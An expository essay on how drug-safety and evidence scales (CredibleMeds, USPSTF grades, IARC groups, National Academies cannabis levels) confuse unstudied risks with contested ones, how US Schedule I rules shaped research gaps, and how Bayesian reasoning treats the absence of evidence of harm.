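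In this matrix, a contested risk has medium or robust evidence and low agreement. An unstudied question has to go under limited evidence, the lowest level, so the matrix doesn't distinguish two weak studies from none. Agreement also has no clear meaning without studies. Experts might all expect the same result on theoretical grounds, and "high agreement" could then sound more reassuring than it should.

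The two ratings also overlap, because authors are supposed to consider consistency when they rate the evidence. The larger problem is probably the number of scales. In the assessment before this guidance, one of the IPCC's three working groups used only the terms for evidence and agreement, and the other two sometimes interpreted the scales for confidence and probability differently. Readers are likely to have more trouble with the scales than the experts who write the reports.

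### Heart rhythm and the CredibleMeds list

CredibleMeds, a drug safety website, lists drugs that lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and recover during each beat. A long QT interval can lead to torsades de pointes, a rhythm disturbance that can be fatal. The site doesn't try to rate the size of this risk.

Drugs with a "known risk" lengthen the QT interval and clearly cause torsades in some people even at recommended doses. Drugs with a "possible risk" lengthen the interval, but there is no good evidence that they cause torsades when taken as recommended. Drugs with a "conditional risk" cause torsades only in certain circumstances, such as an overdose or low blood potassium. The opioid methadone has a known risk, which CredibleMeds identified from cases reported to its team.

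CredibleMeds' *Risk Categories for Drugs that Prolong QT and induce Torsades de Pointes* advises against using its list to rank drugs by toxicity. The warning is necessary because readers can easily mistake "known risk" for "high risk". A drug could cause torsades in one patient in 100,000 and still be listed as "known risk" if the cases were clear enough.

"Possible risk" can also mean either that millions of people have taken the drug without a clear case of torsades or that the drug is so new that few people have taken it, and a patient would want to know which. The list does at least separate evidence about a warning sign, the longer interval, from evidence about the harm itself, which the pregnancy letters never did properly for animal results.

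### "Insufficient" as a level

The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises doctors on preventive care for people without symptoms, rates the size of a service's net benefit (the benefit minus the harm) and its own certainty about that size, but publishes only one letter. A service gets an A if the Task Force is highly certain that the net benefit is substantial. It gets a D if the Task Force is at least moderately certain that the service has no net benefit or does more harm than good. If certainty is low, the Task Force issues an I statement, for "insufficient", however large the benefit or harm appears.

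The Task Force gives a D when there is evidence of no benefit and an I statement when there is no good evidence either way. In 2022, for example, it gave beta carotene supplements a D for preventing heart disease and cancer, because trials had linked them to more lung cancer in people already at high risk. It gave multivitamins an I statement. Doctors should discourage a service with a D. They may offer one with an I statement, but patients should understand that nobody knows whether it does more good than harm.

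A patient may not notice the difference between a D grade and an I statement, though. Most insurers must cover a service without a copay if it has an A or B grade (AcademyHealth, 2026, *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It*). Neither a D grade nor an I statement creates that obligation, so either can leave the patient with a bill.

This also puts pressure on the panel to avoid an I statement. In November 2026, at the Task Force's first meeting on recommendations since March 2025, three invited experts argued for more screening. They acknowledged limited evidence on whether screening improves long-term outcomes in people who are not at elevated risk. Under the Task Force's definitions, that would mean an I statement unless a systematic review found better evidence.

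The I statement still doesn't distinguish a contested question from an unstudied one, because its definition covers evidence that is "lacking, of poor quality, or conflicting". The Task Force publishes its reasons with each statement, but it uses the same letter in all three cases.

The same problem affects the five levels in the National Academies' *The Health Effects of Cannabis and Cannabinoids* (2017), a US expert committee's review that reached nearly 100 conclusions. Cannabinoids are the active compounds in cannabis and related drugs. The table gives one conclusion from each level.

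| Level of evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Conclusive | Oral cannabinoids relieve nausea and vomiting from chemotherapy |
| Substantial | Cannabis use is associated with developing schizophrenia or other psychoses, especially in the most frequent users |
| Moderate | Smoking cannabis is not associated with lung cancer |
| Limited | Smoking cannabis is associated with triggering heart attacks |
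| No or insufficient | The evidence neither supports nor refutes an association with death from cannabis overdose |

This scale usefully let the committee report evidence that an association was absent, as it did for lung cancer. But the levels don't show how large an effect is, or what researchers compared the drug with. Most trials of cannabinoids for chemotherapy nausea date from before 2000, and there is little evidence on how much they add to modern combinations of anti-nausea drugs, so the "conclusive" rating doesn't quite answer the question a patient would ask today. The report's summary also merges its top two levels under "conclusive or substantial", so readers need a fuller account, such as HealthDay's *New Comprehensive Report Looks at Benefits, Harms of Cannabis* (2017), to learn that the evidence was conclusive for nausea but only substantial for chronic pain.

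The scale's lowest category, "no or insufficient evidence", covers mixed findings, a single poor study and no research at all. The committee sometimes used narrower wording, writing that there was "no evidence" on whether cannabis use leads to post-traumatic stress disorder and "insufficient evidence" on later outcomes in children whose mothers smoked cannabis while pregnant. It could have distinguished absent evidence from weak evidence with almost no extra effort by defining the two phrases separately and using them throughout.

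### How people read IARC's cancer groups

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, groups substances and other exposures by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. Exposures in group 1 cause cancer in humans, those in group 2A probably do, and those in group 2B possibly do. Group 3 is for exposures IARC cannot classify. BBEMG's *Hazard classification of IARC*, an explainer from a Belgian research group, notes that the groups don't show how much cancer an exposure causes. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in group 1, although smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer more than tenfold and eating 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%.

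In May 2011, 30 scientists from 14 countries met at IARC and put the radio waves from mobile phones in group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic", which also included coffee until 2016. According to *International and National Expert Group Evaluations*, studies in people showed no overall increase in two kinds of brain tumour, but one of them, glioma, was more common among people who had spent the most hours on the phone. Evidence from animals was limited and evidence for a mechanism was weak. *Exposure Knowledge and Perception of Wireless Communication Technologies* notes that "possibly carcinogenic" sounds dramatic, although it is IARC's weakest category that still points towards an effect.

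Many people seem to take the label as a measure of danger. In an online survey about IARC's press release on mobile phones, most participants misunderstood both the probability wording and the described increase in risk, and they greatly overestimated how large the risk might be. ARPANSA's *Generalisation increases risk perception for all sources of electromagnetic fields*, a commentary from Australia's radiation safety agency, describes an experiment in which all three groups saw sources of electromagnetic fields as riskier after reading about the evaluation. The survey is better evidence of a misreading, because people who learn that something might cause cancer have reason to worry a little more even if they understood what they read.

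Group 2B also has the same fault as category C. It applies the label "possibly carcinogenic" both to exposures that studies in people have linked to cancer, though bias might explain the association, and to exposures that cause cancer in animals but that nobody has studied in people.

### The three examples on each scale

The table applies each scale's logic to the recurring examples. The resulting ratings are unofficial, and several of the scales were built for other kinds of harm. For instance, the letters cover only harm to the fetus, and CredibleMeds covers only heart rhythm.

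| Scale | Opioids with benzodiazepines | Paracetamol in pregnancy and autism | Psilocybin with lithium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy letters | D | C or D, depending on which studies reviewers trust | C |
| Written labels | Increased risk, with rates | Human data do not settle the risk | Seizure reports but no trials, so human data do not settle the risk |
| TERIS | Size given, fair to good data | Minimal or undetermined, fair to good data | Undetermined, very limited data |
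| Interaction databases | Major severity, good documentation | Not an interaction | Major severity, fair documentation at best |
| CredibleMeds | Known risk | No suitable category | Probably not listed |
| IPCC matrix | Robust evidence, high agreement | Medium evidence, low agreement | Limited evidence, agreement unclear |
| Task Force | D for routine use | I statement | I statement |
| National Academies | Substantial | Limited, or no or insufficient | No or insufficient |
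| IARC groups | 1 or 2A | 2B | 3 |

Every scale separates the known risk from the unstudied question. The contested risk has the same rating as the unstudied question on the Task Force's scale, and possibly on the National Academies' scale. IARC's groups separate the two, but only because no animal study has shown that psilocybin with lithium causes harm. One such study could move the combination up to Group 2B, the same group as paracetamol.

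The IPCC matrix is the only short scale here designed to show a dispute. It would work better for drugs with a fourth level of evidence, "none", for which authors would leave agreement blank. The matrix would then have ten combinations, and authors would still have to report the size of the harm separately. The written labels can convey all of this and are less likely to mislead, but they take longer to write and a busy doctor may not read them.

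TERIS and the interaction databases need only two ratings, which may be the best compromise for a patient choosing between drugs. They keep a severe but poorly documented harm from looking like a mild one. They don't convey disputes well, so someone has to explain those in words.

The simplest improvement to a scale that already has an "insufficient" level would be to print the reason next to the rating. The Task Force's definition already lists three reasons, so "I: conflicting" and "I: lacking" would each add only one word. Patients still wouldn't know how large the harm might be, but they would know whether the studies disagree or there are none.

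## Why were so many questions about controlled drugs never studied?

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts restricted drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, contains heroin, LSD, psilocybin, MDMA (ecstasy) and most cannabis. Scientists may study these drugs, but they need extra permission and often struggle to get a supply, which partly explains why so many studies were never done. Other studies would probably not have happened under any law, because no company expected to profit from the answer or because a convincing trial was too hard to design.

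### What Schedule I demands of researchers

A drug belongs in Schedule I if it has a high potential for abuse, no currently accepted medical use in the United States and no accepted safety for use under medical supervision. The Act doesn't define these terms, and *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act* (Kreit, 2026) explains that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which runs the system, has long interpreted them strictly. The schedules are a poor guide to danger. Fentanyl is in Schedule II because doctors use it, although an overdose of fentanyl is far more likely to be fatal than one of psilocybin, which is in Schedule I.

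A drug can also enter Schedule I without anyone reviewing the evidence, because Congress doesn't have to make the findings that the Act requires of DEA. Congress added marijuana, the law's name for most cannabis, in 1970, and permanently added a whole class of fentanyl-like compounds in July 2025. *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post, puts the class at up to 24 million chemicals. Chemists can have made only a tiny fraction of them, so nobody has tested most of them.

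Doctors who are registered to prescribe drugs in Schedules II to V can study those drugs without registering again. To study Schedule I drugs, they need a separate registration, and the Department of Health and Human Services must assess their qualifications and the merits of their research plan. The FDA must also clear any trial in people, as it must for other experimental drugs.

Researchers then have to order the drug in writing, keep records of the orders for two years and take an inventory every two years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025), they must store the drug in a securely locked, solidly built cabinet. Only businesses such as manufacturers and distributors need a safe, a steel cabinet or a vault. DEA also sets a yearly quota for how much of each Schedule I and II drug manufacturers may produce, and can adjust it during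 the year.

Hospitals already handle most of these rules, since Schedule II drugs such as morphine also have quotas and written orders. Supply is a bigger difference. Hospital pharmacies stock morphine but not Schedule I drugs, which no doctor may prescribe, so a research team has to find a licensed manufacturer that makes the drug to clinical standards. Marijuana Moment's *Psychedelics Have ‘Promising Medical Applications,’ Congressional Watchdog Agency Says* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists this search among the difficulties of psychedelic research, along with getting DEA permission and finding suitable rooms.

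Congress has also repeatedly barred federal agencies from spending money on any activity that "promotes the legalization" of a Schedule I drug, except where there is significant medical evidence of a therapeutic advantage or a federally sponsored trial is under way. A clinical trial doesn't promote legalisation in the ordinary sense, but the clause could still make a cautious official hesitate to fund one. In 2021 some members of Congress argued that the clause blocked research on psilocybin, MDMA and marijuana, and tried unsuccessfully to remove it.

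### One farm for all research cannabis

For over 50 years, cannabis researchers could legally get the plant from only one US farm, at the University of Mississippi, and they complained about the quality and quantity of what it supplied. In 2015 Congress set deadlines for DEA to act on applications from other growers. DEA still delayed for years, and a research institute in Arizona took it to court. DEA issued a rule in December 2020, and by March 2023 it had registered seven growers. They must deliver their whole crop to DEA, which buys it and controls the wholesale trade.

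The farm's cannabis was unlike what most people used. *Compromised External Validity* (Vergara, Bidwell and colleagues, 2017) compared it with cannabis sold legally in four US cities. The research cannabis had much less THC, the main intoxicating compound, and was less chemically varied. *Comparative Genetic Structure of Cannabis sativa* (Schwabe, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) found that the research samples were genetically closer to hemp than to most cannabis sold in shops.

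Reviewers using GRADE would call many of the resulting studies indirect evidence. For example, a trial of weak smoked cannabis can show that THC impairs driving, but not how long a driver should wait after eating a strong edible. Researchers couldn't buy that edible and give it to volunteers, because it was illegal under federal law. They could ask people about products they had bought themselves, or test them after they had used one, but the supply rules came close to banning randomised trials of commercial products.

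### The circle that critics describe

A drug stays in Schedule I because it has no accepted medical use. Establishing such a use normally requires trials, which Schedule I makes harder to run. Critics of the law describe this as circular. The Congressional Research Service points out that the same barriers also make it harder to disprove false claims of benefit.

The strength of this criticism depends on what counts as accepted medical use. For about three decades, the agencies used a five-part test that required known and reproducible chemistry, adequate safety studies, well-controlled trials showing that the drug worked, acceptance by qualified experts, and widely available scientific evidence. These requirements are close to what FDA requires to approve a medicine, so a drug without large trials had little chance of passing.

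A company with enough money could still get a drug out of Schedule I. GW Pharmaceuticals ran placebo-controlled trials of cannabidiol (CBD), a non-intoxicating cannabis compound, in patients with severe childhood epilepsies. The FDA approved the medicine, Epidiolex, in June 2018, and three months later the DEA moved it to Schedule V, the least strict schedule. Getting a drug out of Schedule I is much harder when no company wants to pay to test it.

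In 2023 HHS instead used a two-part test for marijuana. HHS asked whether licensed practitioners had widespread experience using the drug medically where states allowed it, and whether at least one of those uses had credible scientific support. It concluded that marijuana passed and recommended moving it to Schedule III.

Opponents of the move see this as a lower standard. According to *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026), from The Drug Report, a site critical of rescheduling, the FDA official who oversaw the review acknowledged that the agency had used the looser two-part test instead of the five-part one. The criticism has some merit. Widespread use shows that doctors accept a treatment, but they have often accepted treatments that later failed in trials. A drug could therefore pass the two-part test even if the evidence for its main use would get only a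 low GRADE rating.

### Was there a moratorium on psychedelic research?

No official order stopped psychedelic research in the decades after 1970, although writers often call the period a moratorium. The Controlled Substances Act allows approved research on Schedule I drugs, and GAO counted more than 340 psychedelic trials that began or finished between 2015 and early 2025, when LSD, psilocybin and MDMA were all in Schedule I. Even so, for some years hardly anyone in the United States gave a psychedelic to a volunteer, and the law is only one possible reason.

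In *The Trials of Psychedelic Therapy* (2018), the historian Matthew Oram gives the Drug Amendments of 1962 a much larger role in the end of LSD research than the usual account does. That account blames prohibition. Psychiatrists studied LSD enthusiastically in the 1950s, the counterculture took it up in the 1960s, and the government ended the research by restricting the drug and then placing it in Schedule I. Congress passed the 1962 law for an unrelated reason, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Companies had previously had to show only that a new drug was safe, and the law also required them to show in well-controlled studies that it worked.

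LSD therapy was hard to test in a controlled trial. Therapists combined the drug with intensive psychotherapy, and many believed that the patient's expectations, the room and the therapist all shaped the result. Controlled trials are designed to hold such things constant to isolate the drug's effect. Therapists who changed their methods to suit a trial could object that they were no longer testing the real treatment, and those who didn't would struggle to persuade the FDA. Sandoz, the Swiss company that made LSD, stopped supplying it in the mid-1960s and never won approval for it.

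The dates of the LSD trials support Oram. In *Lysergic acid diethylamide (LSD) for alcoholism*, Krebs and Johansen (2012) pooled six randomised trials with 536 participants and found that LSD roughly doubled the odds of improvement. All six were published between 1966 and 1970, when research should have been collapsing if prohibition was what stopped it. A group in Maryland kept giving LSD to patients into the 1970s. The six trials averaged only about 90 people each, so researchers at the time could easily have missed a benefit or disagreed about whether there was one.

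Oram's account doesn't explain everything, because the 1962 rules also applied to antidepressants, which companies kept developing. Antidepressants had commercial sponsors, were much easier to compare with a placebo and didn't have LSD's reputation. Prohibition surely made that reputation worse, and it added paperwork for anyone who wanted to try again. The psychiatrist Rick Strassman spent about two years getting permission before he began giving the psychedelic DMT to volunteers in 1990. Researchers could still get permission, but a two-year delay is enough to put off most of them, particularly if they doubt that anyone will fund the next study.

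### Patents, profits and blinding

A company that pays for large trials needs to earn the money back. Nobody can patent a plant that people have used for centuries, or a molecule whose patent expired decades ago, so a competitor could sell the same substance once the trials succeeded. Companies can partly solve this by patenting a new formulation or method of making the drug, or by relying on the temporary market protection that comes with FDA approval. For example, in late 2024 a company began a phase 3 trial of its own LSD product for anxiety, which planned to enrol about 200 people.

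Many questions still have no sponsor. A company testing psilocybin for depression wants a clear result in patients who are likely to do well. It has little reason to enrol people who take lithium, since a seizure could endanger both the volunteer and the project. More than 340 psychedelic trials took place despite Schedule I, but searches have found none that tested this combination. The law made such a trial harder, but sponsors' caution probably better explains why it never happened.

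Blinding is another problem. In a blinded trial, participants don't know whether they received the drug or a placebo, so their expectations should affect both groups equally. But most people can tell whether they have taken a full dose of a psychedelic. Researchers sometimes give the comparison group an ordinary antidepressant or a low dose of the psychedelic instead. Either can make it harder to tell, but participants may still guess correctly, and those who realise they didn't get the full dose may feel worse out of disappointment.

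A trial still produces evidence when participants can tell which treatment they received, but people disagree about how to interpret it. A 2024 review of MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder found that five of six studies supported the therapy's apparent safety and effectiveness. But the FDA's advisers voted against approving it that year, partly because so many participants could tell what they had taken. Making MDMA easier to study would produce more trials, but many participants would still be able to tell.

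### More money for harms than for benefits

The research that was done was lopsided. The National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), the federal agency that studies addiction, provided most of the government's money for cannabis research and also controlled the supply from the Mississippi farm. According to the National Academies' 2017 cannabis review, NIDA spent about $66.1 million on cannabinoid research in the 2015 financial year, of which $10.9 million, or 16.5%, went to studying therapeutic properties.

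O'Grady (2020) reported in *Cannabis research database shows how U.S. funding focuses on harms of the drug* that funders in the United States, Canada and Britain spent about $1.56 billion on cannabis research between 2000 and 2018, roughly half of it on potential harms. US funding leaned towards harms mainly because the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) was the largest funder.

NIDA funded research on drug abuse because that is its job, but no other agency spent nearly as much on studying possible benefits. Anyone who counted publications on cannabis would therefore find more about harm than about benefit, and could conclude that cannabis does more harm than good, when the difference partly reflects which research was funded.

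Funding for research on harms also left some safety questions unstudied. Studies of addiction and heavy recreational use provide evidence about those risks, but a patient may want to know whether a small dose at bedtime is safe with a blood thinner. What readers can infer about a risk from the reason it wasn't studied is a separate question.

### What the law changed between 2022 and 2026

The Medical Marijuana and Cannabidiol Research Expansion Act, which President Biden signed in December 2022, created faster procedures for the DEA to approve marijuana studies and the growers who supply them. It did not change the procedures for studying psilocybin, LSD or MDMA.

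The HALT Fentanyl Act of July 2025 was much broader. It made the restrictions on fentanyl-like compounds permanent and eased research on every drug in Schedule I. Scientists who already have a suitable DEA registration, and whose project has federal funding or FDA clearance, can notify DEA and start 30 days later. Related research sites can share a registration, and scientists already studying a drug can continue if DEA adds it to Schedule I.

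Congress gave DEA until January 2026 to issue rules for these changes, and DEA missed the deadline. In DEA's list of rules published between July and 4 December, no title refers to the changes (DEA, 2026). Scientists have the new rights by law, but they may reasonably be unsure how a local DEA office will apply them.

DEA also keeps adding drugs to Schedule I. In September 2026 it proposed adding five little-studied psychedelics, including DiPT and 5-MeO-MiPT. It had withdrawn a proposal for the same five in 2022 after companies and researchers objected. If the rule becomes final, scientists who want to start studying these drugs will need a Schedule I registration.

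Two proceedings concern marijuana's legal status, and only one has finished. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to move marijuana to Schedule III as quickly as the law allowed. On 23 April 2026 the Justice Department issued a final order that moved only some of it. The table follows the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026).

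| Product | Status after the April 2026 order |
|---|---|
| Marijuana covered by a state medical licence | Schedule III |
| FDA-approved medicines containing THC from the cannabis plant | Schedule III, apparently meant for medicines that FDA approves in future |
| Marinol and Syndros, existing THC medicines | Unchanged, since DEA had already moved them out of Schedule I |
| Marijuana outside the state medical systems, including recreational marijuana | Schedule I |
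| Synthetically derived THC, such as delta-10 | Schedule I |
| Hemp, including CBD from hemp | Not a controlled substance |

The same cannabis can now be in Schedule III when a medical dispensary sells it and in Schedule I when a recreational shop does, even though the evidence about it is the same. The Justice Department's order relied on a power to schedule drugs as international treaties require, which doesn't involve the usual fact-finding. But the acting Attorney General said he had chosen the option closest to HHS's recommendation. In May, opponents asked a federal appeals court to review the order.

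Probably the most useful change for researchers is that they can now obtain marijuana from a state medical licensee without breaking the Controlled Substances Act, so they can study products that patients really use. Moving a drug to Schedule III usually also makes registration easier, but marijuana has its own research rules under the 2022 law. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Consequences of Rescheduling Marijuana* (2025) had warned that these rules would still apply and might limit the effect on research.

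The other proceeding would move all marijuana to Schedule III. DEA held hearings in the summer of 2026 and admitted only opponents of the change as outside participants. The government argued for the change, and its closing brief in August asked the judge to "expeditiously recommend" Schedule III (Hasse, 2026, *Marijuana Rescheduling*).

On 23 September, GAO published a report on how DEA and FDA had evaluated drugs for scheduling from 2020 to 2025. GAO found that DEA had no written policies or procedures for these evaluations, and that FDA had none specifying how staff should conduct them or develop recommendations. FDA officials told GAO that the agency had never defined "potential for abuse" and relied on professional judgement. GAO warned that these gaps could make future decisions inconsistent, and the agencies accepted its recommendations.

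GAO also found that DEA had asked for an HHS evaluation of all 95 substances for which the law required one, and that DEA's decision matched the HHS recommendation in all 84 cases with a final rule. DEA has to accept HHS's scientific and medical findings, so this agreement is weak evidence that the findings were right. GAO made no finding about cannabis, as Hasse (2026) notes in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*.

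The judge paused the case on 29 September to consider the report. NORML, which campaigns for legalisation, reported in *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) that in October he admitted it as evidence, refused to reopen the hearing and gave the parties until 5 November to file their last replies. DEA argued that the gaps didn't undermine its proposal, which opponents disputed. The judge had not yet made his recommendation when Angell (2026) described these filings on 6 November in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*. DEA had published no final rule on the wider proposal by 4 December.

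President Trump also issued an executive order on psychedelics in 2026. A president can direct agencies to consider moving a drug to another schedule but can't move it by executive order. The DEA's list of rules from July to early December shows no change for psilocybin, LSD or MDMA, so scientists studying them still have to meet the Schedule I requirements.

### Why permission has not yet produced evidence

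A researcher who began planning a trial with state-licensed marijuana in April 2026 would still need funding, ethical approval, FDA clearance and participants. Even a fairly small trial can take several years from planning to publication. The evidence available at the end of 2026 therefore comes almost entirely from studies designed under the old rules.

Britain changed its law earlier. In November 2018 it moved cannabis-based medicines from its own Schedule 1, which has similar restrictions, to Schedule 2 and let specialist doctors prescribe them. A year later the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidelines for England, reviewed the research. NICE supported a few uses, such as the cannabis spray Sativex for muscle stiffness in multiple sclerosis. It advised against THC products for chronic pain and said doctors should offer CBD for pain only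 in a clinical trial. It also called for more research on several conditions.

Sativex shows that a strict schedule doesn't always prevent research. GW Pharmaceuticals grew cannabis in Britain under a government licence from the late 1990s and tested the spray while cannabis was still in Schedule 1. Besides the licence, it had a steady supply and a product it could sell. The 2018 change let doctors prescribe many other cannabis products, but it didn't make anyone pay for trials of them. Private clinics could prescribe those products and record how patients felt, but without a comparison group, such records are weak evidence that the products work.

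American patients are in a similar position. In *Therapeutic Use of Cannabis and Cannabinoids*, Hsu, Shah and colleagues (2025) reviewed the previous 15 years of research and found good support for cannabinoid medicines in only a few conditions, mainly nausea from chemotherapy, loss of appetite in people with HIV/AIDS and certain severe childhood epilepsies. They judged the evidence insufficient for most other uses, including chronic pain and insomnia.

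The evidence for the well-supported uses comes mostly from trials of purified or synthetic medicines with a fixed dose, such as dronabinol (the THC in Marinol) and Epidiolex. The April order moved the products that dispensaries sell to Schedule III, and these vary in strength and contain many other compounds. A patient who buys one for insomnia may now be taking a drug with an officially accepted medical use, but the order added no evidence that it will help them sleep.

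## What can be inferred about a risk that nobody has measured?

When nobody has reported that a drug causes a harm, the silence is reassuring only if someone would probably have noticed the harm and reported it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence, shows how reassuring it should be:

posterior odds of harm = prior odds of harm × P(no harm reported | harmful) / P(no harm reported | harmless)

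The prior odds are the odds before taking the lack of reported harm into account. P(no harm reported | harmful) is the probability that nobody would have reported a harm if the drug were harmful. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a drug causes a certain harm, which is odds of 1 to 9. Researchers then run a study with an 80% chance of detecting the harm if it exists (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. They detect no harm. That result had a 20% chance if the drug causes the harm and a 95% chance if it doesn't, a ratio of about 0.21. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio lowers the probability of harm from 10% to about 2.3%.

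If nobody ran a study, nobody could have reported a harm from one, whether or not the drug is harmful. The probability of having no reported harm from a study is therefore 100% in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that the drug is harmful stays at 10%.

A study can also be so small that a non-significant result is not evidence for or against a difference. In the trial of treatments for bleeding veins that Altman and Bland describe, researchers had only a 5% chance of detecting the difference they cared about. By the usual convention, they also had a 5% chance of a significant result if there was no difference. A non-significant result was therefore 95% likely in both cases, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.

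Trials too small to reliably detect a large difference between treatments were common. Altman and Bland cite a survey of 71 trials from 1978–79 without a significant result, of which only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference. They also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Only five had significant results on their own, but all 24 combined showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%.

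In August 1995, Altman and Bland also asked whether anyone should be comfortable with the lack of clear evidence on several suspected dangers to public health, including the spread of BSE (mad cow disease) to people and antimony in cot mattresses as a cause of sudden infant death. At the time, "there is no clear evidence" was a fair description of both. Seven months later, the British government announced that BSE had probably caused a new fatal brain disease in ten people. But an expert inquiry into cot mattresses reported in 1998 that it had found no support for the antimony theory.

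### How much risk a clean record leaves

A harmful drug could injure one user in 100 or one in 10,000. The rule of three, which the statistician James Hanley popularised in 1983, gives an upper limit on that rate when nobody in a study is injured. It puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval at 3/n, where n is the number of people studied, so the limit is 10% for 30 people and 0.1% for 3,000.

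Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have yet to see a disastrous complication, and restrict it to n above 30. At n = 30 the rule is still close to the exact limit, which is 9.5%. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, explain it more memorably. They say that if none of n patients had the event, three cases among another n patients would still be quite possible.

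The table combines this with Bayes' theorem for someone who starts with a 10% probability that a drug causes an injury at the rate shown, then learns that nobody in a study was injured. The calculation assumes that the injury never happens without the drug and that researchers would notice every case.

| Rate of injury if the drug causes it | Probability after 30 people | Probability after 3,000 people |
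|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.6% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.7% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.0% | 7.6% |

A study of 30 people that finds no injuries barely changes any of these probabilities. A study of 3,000 that finds none is enough to dismiss the common injury, but most of the worry about the rare one remains.

The rule of three depends only on n. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should also use whatever else they know, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". This seems right. If 30 people drink a new brand of bottled water and none has a seizure, nobody should take a 10% seizure rate seriously. Worry would be more reasonable if they had taken a drug that closely resembles a known cause of seizures. But analysts with different background knowledge will then draw different conclusions from the same 30 people.

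### Arguments from ignorance

Since John Locke, logic textbooks have listed the argument from ignorance as a fallacy, usually with the example that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Scientists routinely make similar arguments, such as "this drug is safe because no one has found any side effects." *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that the form of the argument isn't the problem, and that the textbook examples are legitimate but very weak inductive arguments. The ghost argument is weak because nobody has a test that would detect ghosts, and there was little reason to believe in them to begin with.

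By the same analysis, an observed side effect is usually more convincing than the absence of one. In the study with 80% power, finding the harm would multiply the odds by 16 (0.80/0.05), while finding nothing divides them by only 4.75 (0.95/0.20).

To test whether people reason this way, Oaksford and Hahn asked participants to read short dialogues, some about whether a drug had side effects, and judge how convinced a character should be. Participants found positive evidence more convincing than negative evidence and 50 tests more convincing than one. They also took account of what the character already believed.

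Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, found the same pattern among 73 students and staff with other topics, such as privatising public transport. The reliability of the source mattered most. On a scale from 0 to 10, arguments from more reliable sources averaged 5.58 and those from less reliable sources 3.21. The gap between positive arguments (4.53) and negative ones (4.27) was much smaller. People evidently respond to the right things, although rating a fictional conversation is very different from deciding whether to take a drug.

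Hahn and colleagues also consider how complete a source is. A railway timetable lists every stop, so a passenger can safely infer that the train doesn't stop at an unlisted station. Finding no mention of a secret treaty between two countries in newspaper archives is much weaker evidence that none exists.

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, distinguish denying something from not mentioning it. They showed 95 students a university application from a would-be mathematician. When his maths teacher wrote only that he was punctual and tried to look smart, students rated him lower than before. The same words from a tutor who met him once a term had no reliable effect, because the tutor might not have known whether he was good at maths.

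Drug information works the same way. If a leaflet doesn't mention seizures, that is reassuring when the manufacturer tested the drug in thousands of people and had to list every serious reaction. The omission is much less reassuring about something the manufacturer never examined, such as what happens when someone takes the drug with psilocybin.

### What the reason for the gap adds

The ratio for an unstudied question is exactly 1 only if the reason nobody studied it is unrelated to whether the drug is harmful. The table gives rough values for four possible reasons, starting from a 10% probability of harm.

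| Why there are no results | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The law blocked the research | About 1 | About 10% |
| Nobody would pay for it | 1, or up to about 1.2 if sponsors feared the result | 10–12% |
| Experts thought it unnecessary after wide use | Perhaps 0.4 for an obvious harm, but near 1 for a subtle one | 4–10% |
| Researchers did the study and withheld the results | Perhaps 9 | About 50% |

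Congress can restrict a whole class of drugs without examining each one, as the history of Schedule I shows, so a restriction is little evidence of any particular danger. Sometimes officials ban a drug because people died. Those deaths are evidence, but they belong in the prior probability, and it would be a mistake to count them again as a reason to be suspicious of the lack of data.

The absence of a study is usually uninformative too when the reason is lack of money, because whether a company can patent a drug has nothing to do with whether the drug causes seizures. But a company might also avoid a study because it expects a bad result. If dangerous combinations went unstudied 95% of the time and safe ones 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 1.19 and the probability would rise to about 12%. This small increase disappears if the company was worried by case reports that the reader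 has already taken into account.

When experts think a study is unnecessary because people have used a drug for years without trouble, that record can be evidence of safety. The 0.4 in the table is based on the assumption that ordinary use would have revealed the harm 60% of the time. That figure is plausible for a sudden and strange harm, like patients turning blue, but far too high for a drug that causes a fifth more heart attacks in elderly people, many of whom would have had one anyway.

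If a study was finished but its results never appeared, harm is more likely. Suppose a public registry lists such a study, which had 80% power to detect the harm. Among the antidepressant trials registered with the FDA, 22 of 36 unwelcome results went unpublished, compared with only 1 of 38 welcome ones. If researchers suppressed findings about harm at the same rates, the study would have a 49% chance of going unpublished if the drug is harmful and a 5.6% chance if it is harmless. If the probability of harm was 10% beforehand, it would rise to about 50%. This is only a rough guide, since those trials tested whether the drugs worked, not whether they were harmful.

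Missing results are much stronger evidence when the study is known to exist. If there were only a 10% chance that anyone had run it, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.05 and the probability would rise from 10% to 10.4%. A trial registry entry with no results can therefore be strong evidence, whereas a vague suspicion that companies hide things adds very little.

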